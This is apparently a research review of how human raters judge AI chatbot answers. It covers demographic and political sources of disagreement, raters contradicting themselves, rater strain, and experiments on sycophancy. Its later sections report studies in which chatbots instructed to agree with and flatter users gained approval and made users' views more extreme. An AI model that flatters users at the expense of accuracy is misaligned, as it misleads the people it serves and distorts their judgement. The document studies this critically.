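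People who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not make it into the model as separate predictors. Ten demographic and psychological traits were statistically significant, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Adding combinations of traits, such as political views together with experience of toxicity, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3%.

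Li and colleagues rightly point out that the design limits what traits can explain, because most of the variation comes from differences between prompts. Those differences should not count when asking why people disagree about the same prompt. If the 27.3% explained by prompt features is set aside, traits explain about 3% of the remaining variation, or about 9% when combinations of traits are included. The 9% is probably too high. The model with combinations used 24 predictors for 100 people, and even 24 random numbers per person would explain about a quarter of the differences between their average ratings. The researchers used a method that penalises unnecessary predictors, but it may not have fully removed this inflation.

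A rater's own earlier ratings were more informative than their background. Given 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 25 points when it was given the panel's average ratings instead. So people differ in ways that persist at least through one session, even though their backgrounds explain little of the difference. Some of the improvement may just reflect how high each person tends to rate.

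### Significant differences that explain little

Suppose 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals say whether an answer about abortion is biased, and 55% of the conservatives say yes, compared with 45% of the liberals. If the groups did not really differ, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 such surveys. But consider how often two people disagree:

- Two conservatives, or two liberals: 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time.
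- A conservative and a liberal: 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time.

So two members of the same group disagree almost as often as two people from opposite groups. The share of variance that politics explains is the variance of the two group averages divided by the total variance. Each group is 0.05 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the share is:

0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01, or 1%

Adding more raters makes the difference more statistically significant but doesn't change the share of variance that politics explains. With 50 people in each group, the same gap would not be significant, but politics would still explain 1% of the variance. Politics would explain most of the variance only if the groups were much further apart. If 90% of conservatives and 10% of liberals called the answer biased, politics would explain 64%, and two conservatives would disagree only 18% of the time.

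In the lynching conversation, for example, race explains about 11% of the variance among the 48 Black and white raters if "unsure" counts as not unsafe. This is a large effect for rating data. Two white raters disagree 48% of the time, two Black raters 44% of the time, and a Black rater and a white rater 55% of the time. Race still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, even though Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate a substantial difference.

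Even when group membership explains only a small share of the variation in ratings, the make-up of a panel matters, because a gap of ten percentage points between groups can change which answer wins a majority vote. But a developer can't predict an individual's rating from her party, and adding a few people from each group doesn't guarantee that a panel will include the main points of view.

Recent studies of how people label social media posts, a different task from rating model answers, also mostly find that raters' characteristics explain a small share of the variance. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labeled posts about a US election. Political ideology was most closely linked to whether they called a post speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27. Cramér's V measures association from 0 to 1, and for a yes-or-no label its square is the share of variance explained, here about 7%.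 Party affiliation explained about 3% of the same label and 0.5% of whether people called a post a conspiracy theory.

A significance test and an agreement score can lead to different conclusions about whether raters' political party matters. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents classified comments about Covid vaccination. Party had a significant effect on how they classified a comment's subject (p < 0.001), but agreement between Democrats and Republicans (kappa = 0.509) was the same as agreement among all the raters. Party had no significant effect on whether they thought the commenter expressed regret, but agreement was lower between Republicans and independents (kappa = 0.37) than between Democrats and independents (kappa = 0.50).

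Significance tests can also exaggerate the evidence for group differences by counting every rating separately. The trait analysis in PluriHarms allowed for differences between prompts but not for each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. If a conservative rater was strict, her 150 ratings therefore counted as 150 separate pieces of evidence about conservatives. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave each rater a separate baseline when they reanalysed two datasets of online comments, one rated for offensiveness and the other for hate speech. No demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect by itself in either dataset, although an earlier analysis of the offensiveness data had found demographic effects. Some traits did matter for particular texts. For example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more. The method shrinks small effects towards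 zero by design, so the results don't show that traits have no effect.

There is some evidence that moral values explain disagreement better than demographics do. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters, cites a study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people judged which of 19 values a social media post expressed. For eight of the values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Demographics may also be a poor substitute for asking about values, since *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between raters' moral profiles and their gender or age. However, the traits in PluriHarms included moral values and empathy, and the total was still only 2.3%.

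A rater's own position on the issue probably matters most when an answer takes a side, but none of these figures measures its effect. In the PARETO dataset of political answers, average approval was about 0.25 higher for answers that argued the rater's side than for answers that argued the other side. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.3, the rater's position would explain roughly 15% of the variance. It would explain almost none of the variance for the balanced answer, which both sides rated almost equally on average. Opinion therefore seems to matter far more for some answers than for others, and a single figure for "the effect of politics" can hide this difference.

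### Error to correct or information to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting ratings. The traditional approach treats disagreement as error, with good reason, since some raters don't read the text and some instructions are confusing. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues also suggests that detailed guidelines can remove much of the disagreement. A developer who keeps every conflicting rating as a legitimate point of view also treats careless ratings as legitimate. And a model asked about abortion has to give some answer, so a developer who records that people are divided still has to choose one.

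Statisticians have developed ways to do better than a majority vote when a correct label exists. Xu and Jurgens trace many of them to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. It estimates the probability that rater j gives item i the label y, based on the item's unknown true label z and the rater's error rates a:

p(yᵢⱼ | zᵢ, aⱼ)

A computer starts with an initial estimate of the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater disagrees with them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. This works well for questions such as whether an answer gives the right date for *Roe v. Wade*.

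But suppose 70 liberals and 30 conservatives judge whether answers about abortion are biased, and each group largely agrees internally. The method would probably treat the liberals' judgements as correct and the conservatives as bad at the task. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would only strengthen that result. Yet the conservatives may be reading carefully and applying a consistent standard, which is the best argument for treating disagreement as information.

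Xu and Jurgens find that newer methods increasingly predict each rater's judgement separately instead of assuming one true label. They distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. They also warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that individuals share the average view of their group.

Being predictable doesn't make a rating worth following. For example, a rater who always prefers the longer answer without reading it is easy to predict. A rater can also be sincere but inconsistent, giving a different judgement when she sees the same answer again. Predicting ratings can show that disagreement has a pattern, but not whether the pattern comes from values, taste or bad habits.

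Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, try to settle the dispute by sorting tasks into three categories from earlier research. In manifest tasks, raters record something directly visible, so disagreement means somebody made a mistake. In latent pattern tasks, guidelines can define what to look for, but some cases remain ambiguous. In latent projective tasks, raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so reasonable people will disagree. For an answer about abortion, counting the paragraphs on each side would be a manifest task, deciding whether the answer reaches a verdict would be a latent pattern task, and judging whether it is fair would be a latent projective task.

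They recommend reducing noise in every type of task through clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and small pilot studies, but they warn against trying to define a subjective idea exhaustively. In one case they describe, researchers classifying violence on television worked so hard to get raters to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have shared that judgement, even though the raters were consistent.

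Their own case study shows how hard it is to preserve disagreement once a decision is needed. A technology company had to choose between two filters meant to stop a chatbot from answering inappropriate questions. On 7,795 questions from PRISM, the filters barely agreed (kappa = 0.09), mostly because one flagged 988 questions that the other let through. The researchers asked 80 people whether a sample of 50 of these questions required a subjective or value-based answer, and agreement among them was low (alpha = 0.21). The researchers averaged the responses, found that the average leaned towards yes for most questions, and recommended the stricter filter.

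That was a sensible way to reach a decision, but it turned a divided panel's judgments into one policy for everybody. Also, the participants judged whether questions required a value-based answer, not whether the company should block them. Someone might agree that a question about religion involves values and still want the chatbot to answer it. Asking people directly about blocking would have made the study more informative.

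Raters can disagree because some know more than others, not only because they are careless or hold different values. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in the Netherlands and the United States in which people judged what position, if any, a sentence expressed on a political issue. People who knew more about politics were more likely to see a position in sentences that did not explicitly state one. A strict rule would count these responses as mistakes, although they may be close to how informed readers understand political language.

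Having many people rate every text is expensive, so a developer could reserve large panels for texts likely to divide people. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict when raters would disagree about the values behind an argument. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of flagged arguments that raters did disagree about with the share of all such arguments that the model flagged. However, the researchers counted an argument as subjective if even one rater differed, so a single careless response was enough. A model trained this way could flag texts that are merely confusing as well as those that divide people because of their values.

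Developers can at least keep each person's rating alongside any combined label, because nobody can recover the minority's views from the majority label alone. Keeping the ratings doesn't settle how developers should use them. Xu and Jurgens find that assessments of fairness in this field mostly describe how well models predict different groups' ratings, without establishing what a fair result would be.

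## The same rater judging the same answer twice

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often changed their answers, and that on several issues the changes looked random. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway. If crowd workers do the same when they rate a model's answers about abortion, a rater might give an answer 30 one week and 80 the next, and some of the disagreement between raters has nothing to do with their views.

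Test-retest consistency is the extent to which a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same answer again. Researchers can't measure it by comparing raters with each other. They have to show the same rater an answer twice, which they rarely do because a repeat costs as much as a new rating and doesn't make the dataset any larger.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants return after three days and compare the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

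Low consistency also limits how much raters can agree with each other. Suppose every rater has a settled preference but clicks against it 20% of the time. A rater who judges the same answers twice will then make the same choice in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Two raters with the same preferences will also agree in only 68% of cases, and a developer could mistake their disagreements in the other 32% for a difference in taste or politics.

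Raters are much steadier on some tasks. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Every second score was within one point of the first, though this margin is generous, since two scores picked at random would be that close 52% of the time. The raters agreed much less with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for overall similarity), so they seem to have had fairly stable standards that other raters didn't share.

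### Why the second judgement may differ

Non-attitudes are one reason. People who have no opinion often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Their answers don't predict what they do and don't fit with their other views. Well-informed people also give such answers when asked about something they have never considered.

With a constructed preference, the rater does make a judgement, but she forms it on the spot from whatever considerations are on her mind. Small changes can affect what comes to mind. In a well-known experiment, people chose differently when told that a treatment had a 90% survival rate than when told it had a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, a rater might sincerely find a balanced answer about abortion refreshingly calm after an argument online, and just as sincerely find it evasive on a day when she wants a straight answer.

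A constructed preference can still be useful for training. If a rater picks answer A over answer B 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but say it doesn't apply if the rater has no preference at all, or if her choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first. They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and improving the rating task when raters are constructing their preferences.

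### How often PRISM's raters contradicted themselves

To find out how common the problem is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where people scored model answers, and PluriHarms, where they scored how harmful prompts were. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts with scores from the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

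They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs. This median probably comes from a much larger pool of pairs than the overall rate of 20% does. In the paper's appendix, the researchers count 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The 56% and 20% figures could also fit together if a few very consistent people had rated most of the pairs, but the larger pool is a simpler explanation.

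The 23.7-point average gap that they report for PRISM probably comes from it too. For all 683 pairs to average 23.7 points, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have needed an average gap of about 63 points, even if every consistent pair had differed by 14. The 44 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined closely had an average gap of only 35.

The larger pool may not measure inconsistency. The software matched prompts, and Kirk and colleagues had shown participants up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so the 8,011 conversations could have produced up to 48,066 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. The appendix's figure of 43,933 is close to that, which suggests that most of its pairs may be of this kind. If so, a participant who gave one model's answer 85 and another's 60 was rating different answers, as the task required, and the 56%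 is no evidence that the typical PRISM rater contradicts herself.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller pool, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. The answers in the other pairs were presumably similar, but a rater could have had a good reason to prefer one. From these 65, the researchers removed 21 pairs in which different models had written the same text, which left 44. They don't report how many identical answers received similar scores both times, so these figures aren't enough to calculate a test-retest rate for PRISM.

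### The 44 identical answers

The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four types. Two were non-attitudes and constructed preferences. The other two were "measurement artifact", for signs that a rater had misread or misunderstood the task, and "genuine (uncrystallized)", for real but unsettled opinions.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
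|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks, such as writing a story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would produce such scores. Another rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In an example of a measurement artifact, a rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words.

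The researchers selected the 44 cases because each had a gap of at least 15 points. The 57% is a share of these large inconsistencies, so it doesn't measure how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases themselves. They coded each one for its type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria supported different scores, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then chose a category by judgement, with no fixed formula. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and they report no second coder, so the reliability of the categories is unknown.

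The coding also makes one of the main findings partly circular. The researchers report that content strongly predicted the category, but they had used content to assign the category. They were almost bound to code a greeting as a non-attitude, because nobody is likely to have strong feelings about one, and they could almost never code a political answer that way. Converse, however, applied the idea of non-attitudes to political issues on which many people do have strong feelings. If a rater with no view on abortion moved the slider at random, her scores would be non-attitudes in his sense, but the researchers would probably have called them constructed preferences.

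These cases therefore can't show whether non-attitudes are common on contested questions. Only four of the 44 were value-laden, and three of those were classed as constructed. The paper's abstract says that such failures are common in the judgements about values that matter most for AI, but the non-attitudes it found in PRISM were all about generic or factual content. Greetings may be so common among the cases because a model is more likely to repeat itself word for word in reply to "Hello" than to a question about abortion.

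Participants may have given some of these repeat ratings at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed them two answers from the same model side by side, and the two could be identical. In one published case, the model told a user it was happy to have given tips on "better investing your money", and the user scored this reply 100 and 50. A reply that specific probably appeared twice on the same screen. Four of the nine published PRISM cases include a score of exactly 50, so some participants may have scored one copy and left the other near the middle of the slider. The difference in scores would still be noise, but it wouldn't show that anyone's opinion had changed over time.

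### The same request in different words

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so its 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts. One of the researchers judged that both prompts asked for the same thing in three of the pairs. In the other four, one prompt was supposed to be more harmful. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps about its pupils should have been rated more harmful than asking how it records their grades.

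The figure of 240 inconsistencies includes gaps between prompts that were supposed to get different scores. According to the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, which the researchers classed as consistent. A better measure is the 78 observations (11.6%) that the researchers called strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, a rater's scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

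The table shows the three equivalent pairs.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to the surface wording of two equivalent requests. But the second prompt refers to maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering to someone who knows little about reactors. The rater may have misunderstood the prompt rather than lacked a stable view about harm.

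The researchers also tested different wordings in a survey of 15 people, and two of them (about 13%) changed their scores by at least 15 points. The sample is too small for this result to add much.

### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

The most consequential claim in the paper is that inconsistency makes content look less harmful than it is. To test this, the researchers sorted PluriHarms' prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

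inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores of the same size

A low ratio means a rater's scores within a theme are closer together than her scores overall. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so they were more consistent than random grouping would predict. The half of the panel with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters equally biases the results towards leniency.

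This ratio measures whether a rater gives similar scores to different prompts on the same theme, not whether she gives the same prompt the same score twice. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with many levels of harm. If one prompt asked how to buy a gun legally and another how to smuggle guns, a careful rater would give them very different scores, and her ratio would go up because she noticed the difference.

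The top of the scale creates another problem, although the ratio handles the simplest case, a rater who scores everything between 95 and 100. Her scores vary about as little overall as they do within a theme, so her ratio is close to 1 and she doesn't look especially consistent.

But a rater who gives the maximum score only on harmful themes can look more consistent than he is. For example, a set of six prompts might have three about self-harm and three about milder subjects. A lenient rater gives the self-harm prompts 60, 80 and 100 and the others 0, 20 and 40. Her variance is 400 within the self-harm theme and 1,400 overall, a ratio of 0.29. A stricter rater sees the same differences between the prompts but would score each one 40 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, he gives all three self-harm prompts 100 and the others 40, 60 and 80. His ratio is 0, so he looks perfectly consistent.

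This ceiling effect would produce a negative correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings even if strict and lenient raters were equally reliable. The researchers report no check for it. It may explain only part of the −0.65 correlation, but until someone rules it out, the evidence that inconsistency lowers harm ratings is weak.

The claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts relies on the same ratio. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, using 50 as the cutoff. The verdict differed from the full panel's on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the panel, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. These percentages add up to 18.6%. If the published figure is this sum, it overstates the effect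 of removing the inconsistent raters, which changed only 11.3% of the verdicts.

Removing half the panel at random would probably have changed some verdicts too, especially for prompts near the cutoff, but the researchers report no such comparison. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the panel's average by only about half as much.

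Developers should therefore be cautious about filtering raters this way. Lenient raters may sincerely believe that a model should help with more kinds of requests, and excluding them would remove that opinion from the data along with any noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

A developer also could not easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance, because demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency. In the researchers' statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio they used to measure inconsistency, and the individual rater for about 11%.

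### Noise models, averaging and inattention

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that statistical models can already allow for error-prone raters and difficult items. They reply that this treats different problems as one. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. That is a good reason to find out why a rating changed. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't easily handle a bias towards leniency, but this argument relies on the ratio and so has the same problems.

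Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings. The researchers say this fails when errors are systematic, and their table has evidence for both positions. Averaging worked very well for the prompts about app security, where more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points but the averages differed by only 1.1 points. For the reactor prompts, the averages differed by 14.9 points, and more raters would only have measured that difference more precisely. A developer would have to try more than one wording to tell which case applies.

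A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they were related to the content and wording. This doesn't rule out inattention. Li and colleagues report that the median participant took 65 minutes to complete the session, which included all 150 prompts. Someone can pass a few checks and still lose focus between them. Inattention could also depend on content, since people are probably more careless with a greeting than with a question about religion.

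The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to estimate individual consistency and, for important datasets, repeating 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks. This advice is probably the most useful part of the paper, because a developer who followed it with answers about abortion and immigration would have direct evidence of how stable people's judgements are, which the accidental repeats in PRISM can't provide. Repeats still wouldn't show whether raters understood the criterion in the same way.

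### Tired and distressed raters

Working conditions may also change a rater's judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distressing material could change what raters prefer. They use "rater state" to mean a person's current mood, attention and ability to regulate her emotions. Their main prediction is that raters under strain will favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move quickly to practical advice.

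Adding more raters wouldn't remove such a bias if strain pushed their choices in the same direction. Let p₀ be the usual probability that a rater prefers the more comforting answer, f the share of ratings made under strain, and δ the change that strain causes. The overall probability is then:

p = p₀ + fδ

If 20% of ratings came from strained raters and strain added 15 percentage points to their preference for one answer, an evenly split preference would become 53% to 47%. This change is small for one pair of answers, but a reward model could learn it if it occurred across many similar prompts.

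Raters who work for the same company and see the same material may also be affected at the same time, in which case a large workforce provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings within each group, would provide only about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. The correlation wouldn't change the average bias, but it would make the average much less certain.

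All these numbers are illustrative, and the proposal contains no data on raters. It cites evidence of psychological strain among people who moderate disturbing content, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare model answers. The planned pilot study would analyse the answers of three versions of an open language model. It could show whether the proposed measures of emotional language work, but not whether distress had changed any ratings. Testing that would require companies' internal records or an experiment that varied the raters' conditions.

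Their hypothesis mainly concerns emotional support, so it may not apply to political answers. But it suggests a weakness in repeating items within a single session. A rater who is exhausted or upset may give an answer about abortion the same low score twice in an afternoon, and a different score after a week off. Repeating items on different days would be more likely to reveal this inconsistency.

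### Answers written by AI

For a repeated item to measure a worker's consistency, the worker must also be the one judging it each time. A worker could instead paste the task into a chatbot and submit its reply. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from using language models to write their survey responses, but readers can't tell from this instruction alone how many participants followed it.

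Written explanations are the most obvious task to hand to a chatbot because they take the most effort, but a worker could just as easily ask one which of two answers is better. Ordinary quality checks might not reveal this, because a chatbot can follow written instructions and would probably pass simple attention checks. If many workers used the same chatbot, they would tend to agree with each other, which would raise kappa and make the data look more reliable. On a contested question, any political lean in the chatbot's judgements would then appear to be the panel's opinion. Repeated items might not help, because a worker using a chatbot that gives the same verdict every time would look unusually consistent.

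## Experiments on what sways a rater

A rater may prefer an answer about abortion because it agrees with her, because it sounds friendly, or because she has heard good things about the model that wrote it. Researchers can't easily separate these reasons using existing ratings, since answers that agree with a rater often differ in other ways too. In an experiment, they change one of these factors, randomly decide who gets which version, and compare the ratings.

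### Agreement with the rater

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or candour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for its causes in existing preference data. According to the summary in *I understand your perspective*, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a correct one. Fortune (2026) quotes the paper's conclusion that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". The words "likely" and "in part" are appropriate because an answer that shares the user's view may also be clearer or more useful.

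Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effect of agreement directly in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Two used conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked four posts in which the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

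The table shows how much higher the ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the reply took the participant's side.

| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Belief that they were in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit conflicts, also varying the tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 |
| Reddit conflicts, also varying the stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 |
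| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 |

The effect on quality ratings was modest, given how different the replies were. In the live chat it was about 9%, which implies that people criticised by the model still rated its replies around 5 out of 7.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference was a reward for agreement and how much a penalty for criticism. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as implicit support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeing model with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its five studies add a model that challenges the user. This design would help separate these effects.

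The replies changed what people thought of their own behaviour (last column of the table) more than they changed the quality ratings. If a researcher asks for a rater's opinion only after the rater has read the answer, the answer may already have changed that opinion. The PARETO study of political answers avoided this problem by asking for people's positions first.

### Agreement on policy questions

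Political questions differ from personal conflicts in that people may have held a view on them for years. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans discuss three policy proposals with a chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant talked to GPT-5.4-mini with one of four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, and stay respectful. Two sycophantic versions were told to agree and validate, one with mild instructions and the other with strong ones. A baseline version had no instructions about its manner.

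People liked the objective version least. The table shows its adjusted ratings compared with the baseline, on five-point scales.

| Criterion | Objective minus baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | −0.78 | −1.03 to −0.53 |
| Satisfaction | −0.64 | −0.90 to −0.39 |
| Trust | −0.52 | −0.78 to −0.25 |

The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these criteria, possibly because the baseline was already agreeable. On three sets of test questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

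Naveed and Fain describe their result as a gap between accuracy and approval. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version still gave correct answers 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. But the people who rated the chatbots were discussing policy, and none of them compared an accurate answer with an inaccurate one. So although people gave lower ratings to a version that is more reliable under pressure, the study doesn't show that they prefer errors.

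Participants may also have disliked becoming less sure of their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. A developer who wants a model to help people think about immigration might count some lost confidence as a success, even if it lowers satisfaction.

Measured as a share of the rating scale's full range, the agreement effect varies considerably between studies. Agreement raised quality ratings by 8% to 15% in the experiments on personal conflicts. In Naveed and Fain's study, the baseline's advantage in satisfaction was 16%, and in PARETO, people rated answers arguing their own side about 25% higher than answers arguing the other side. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different criteria and only PARETO's one-sided answers argued a fixed political position. But they give no reason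 to expect agreement to matter less on political questions than in personal advice.

### Agreeing with a reply and choosing it

*I understand your perspective* showed workers two replies that argued against an online post, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by a person whose reply had changed the poster's mind. Workers judged whether they agreed with each reply and, separately, which was more persuasive. Three workers judged the replies to each of 100 posts, and the majority chose the model's reply for 83 of the posts. The workers agreed with each other unusually well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79.

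The published totals are enough to work out how these choices relate to the workers' opinions of the replies, using the majority view for each post.

| Reply that most workers agreed with | Posts | Majority chose the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 50 (86%) |
| Only the model's | 34 | 31 (91%) |
| Only the person's | 8 | 2 (25%) |

When workers agreed with both replies, they still overwhelmingly chose the model's, so agreement can't explain most of its success. They usually chose the person's reply when it was the only one they agreed with. There were only eight such posts, but the drop from 86% to 25% in how often workers chose the model's reply is unlikely to be chance.

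It's less clear whether workers chose a reply because they already agreed with it, or came to agree with it because its argument was strong. The researchers asked workers whether they agreed with the original post before showing them the replies, but asked whether they agreed with a reply only after they had read it. An experiment could settle this by asking people for their opinion on, say, gun control and then randomly assigning them equally well-written arguments for or against it.

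### When one-sided chatbots seem unbiased

Studies of political answers often ask raters to judge bias instead of quality. This should reduce the influence of raters' opinions if they can recognise when an answer is biased in their favour. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people are not very good at this. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased.

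*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's, and it had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly balanced, so the result doesn't simply reflect one party's view of chatbots.

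People reasonably called the chatbot that disagreed with them biased, since the researchers had told it to take the other side. But they didn't say the same of the chatbot that agreed with them, which was designed to be just as one-sided. This is some of the best evidence that a rating of "unbiased" can partly mean "agrees with me".

In the experiments on personal conflicts, participants also failed to notice bias in their favour, but they didn't call critical models biased. In the preprint of that work, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the agreeing and disagreeing models as objective, fair or honest about equally often. The difference may come from the method, because participants made these remarks spontaneously and weren't asked directly about bias. People may also accept a chatbot's criticism about an argument with a friend more readily than its arguments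 against their views on abortion.

These findings make it harder to use bias ratings to measure a model's politics, even when a panel has equal numbers from each side. A middling average could come from a one-sided answer that half the panel called neutral and the other half called very biased. Reporting each side's ratings separately would show this split.

The conversations also changed people's opinions slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes on gun control 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, which suggests a default model doesn't always act like a deliberately sycophantic one.

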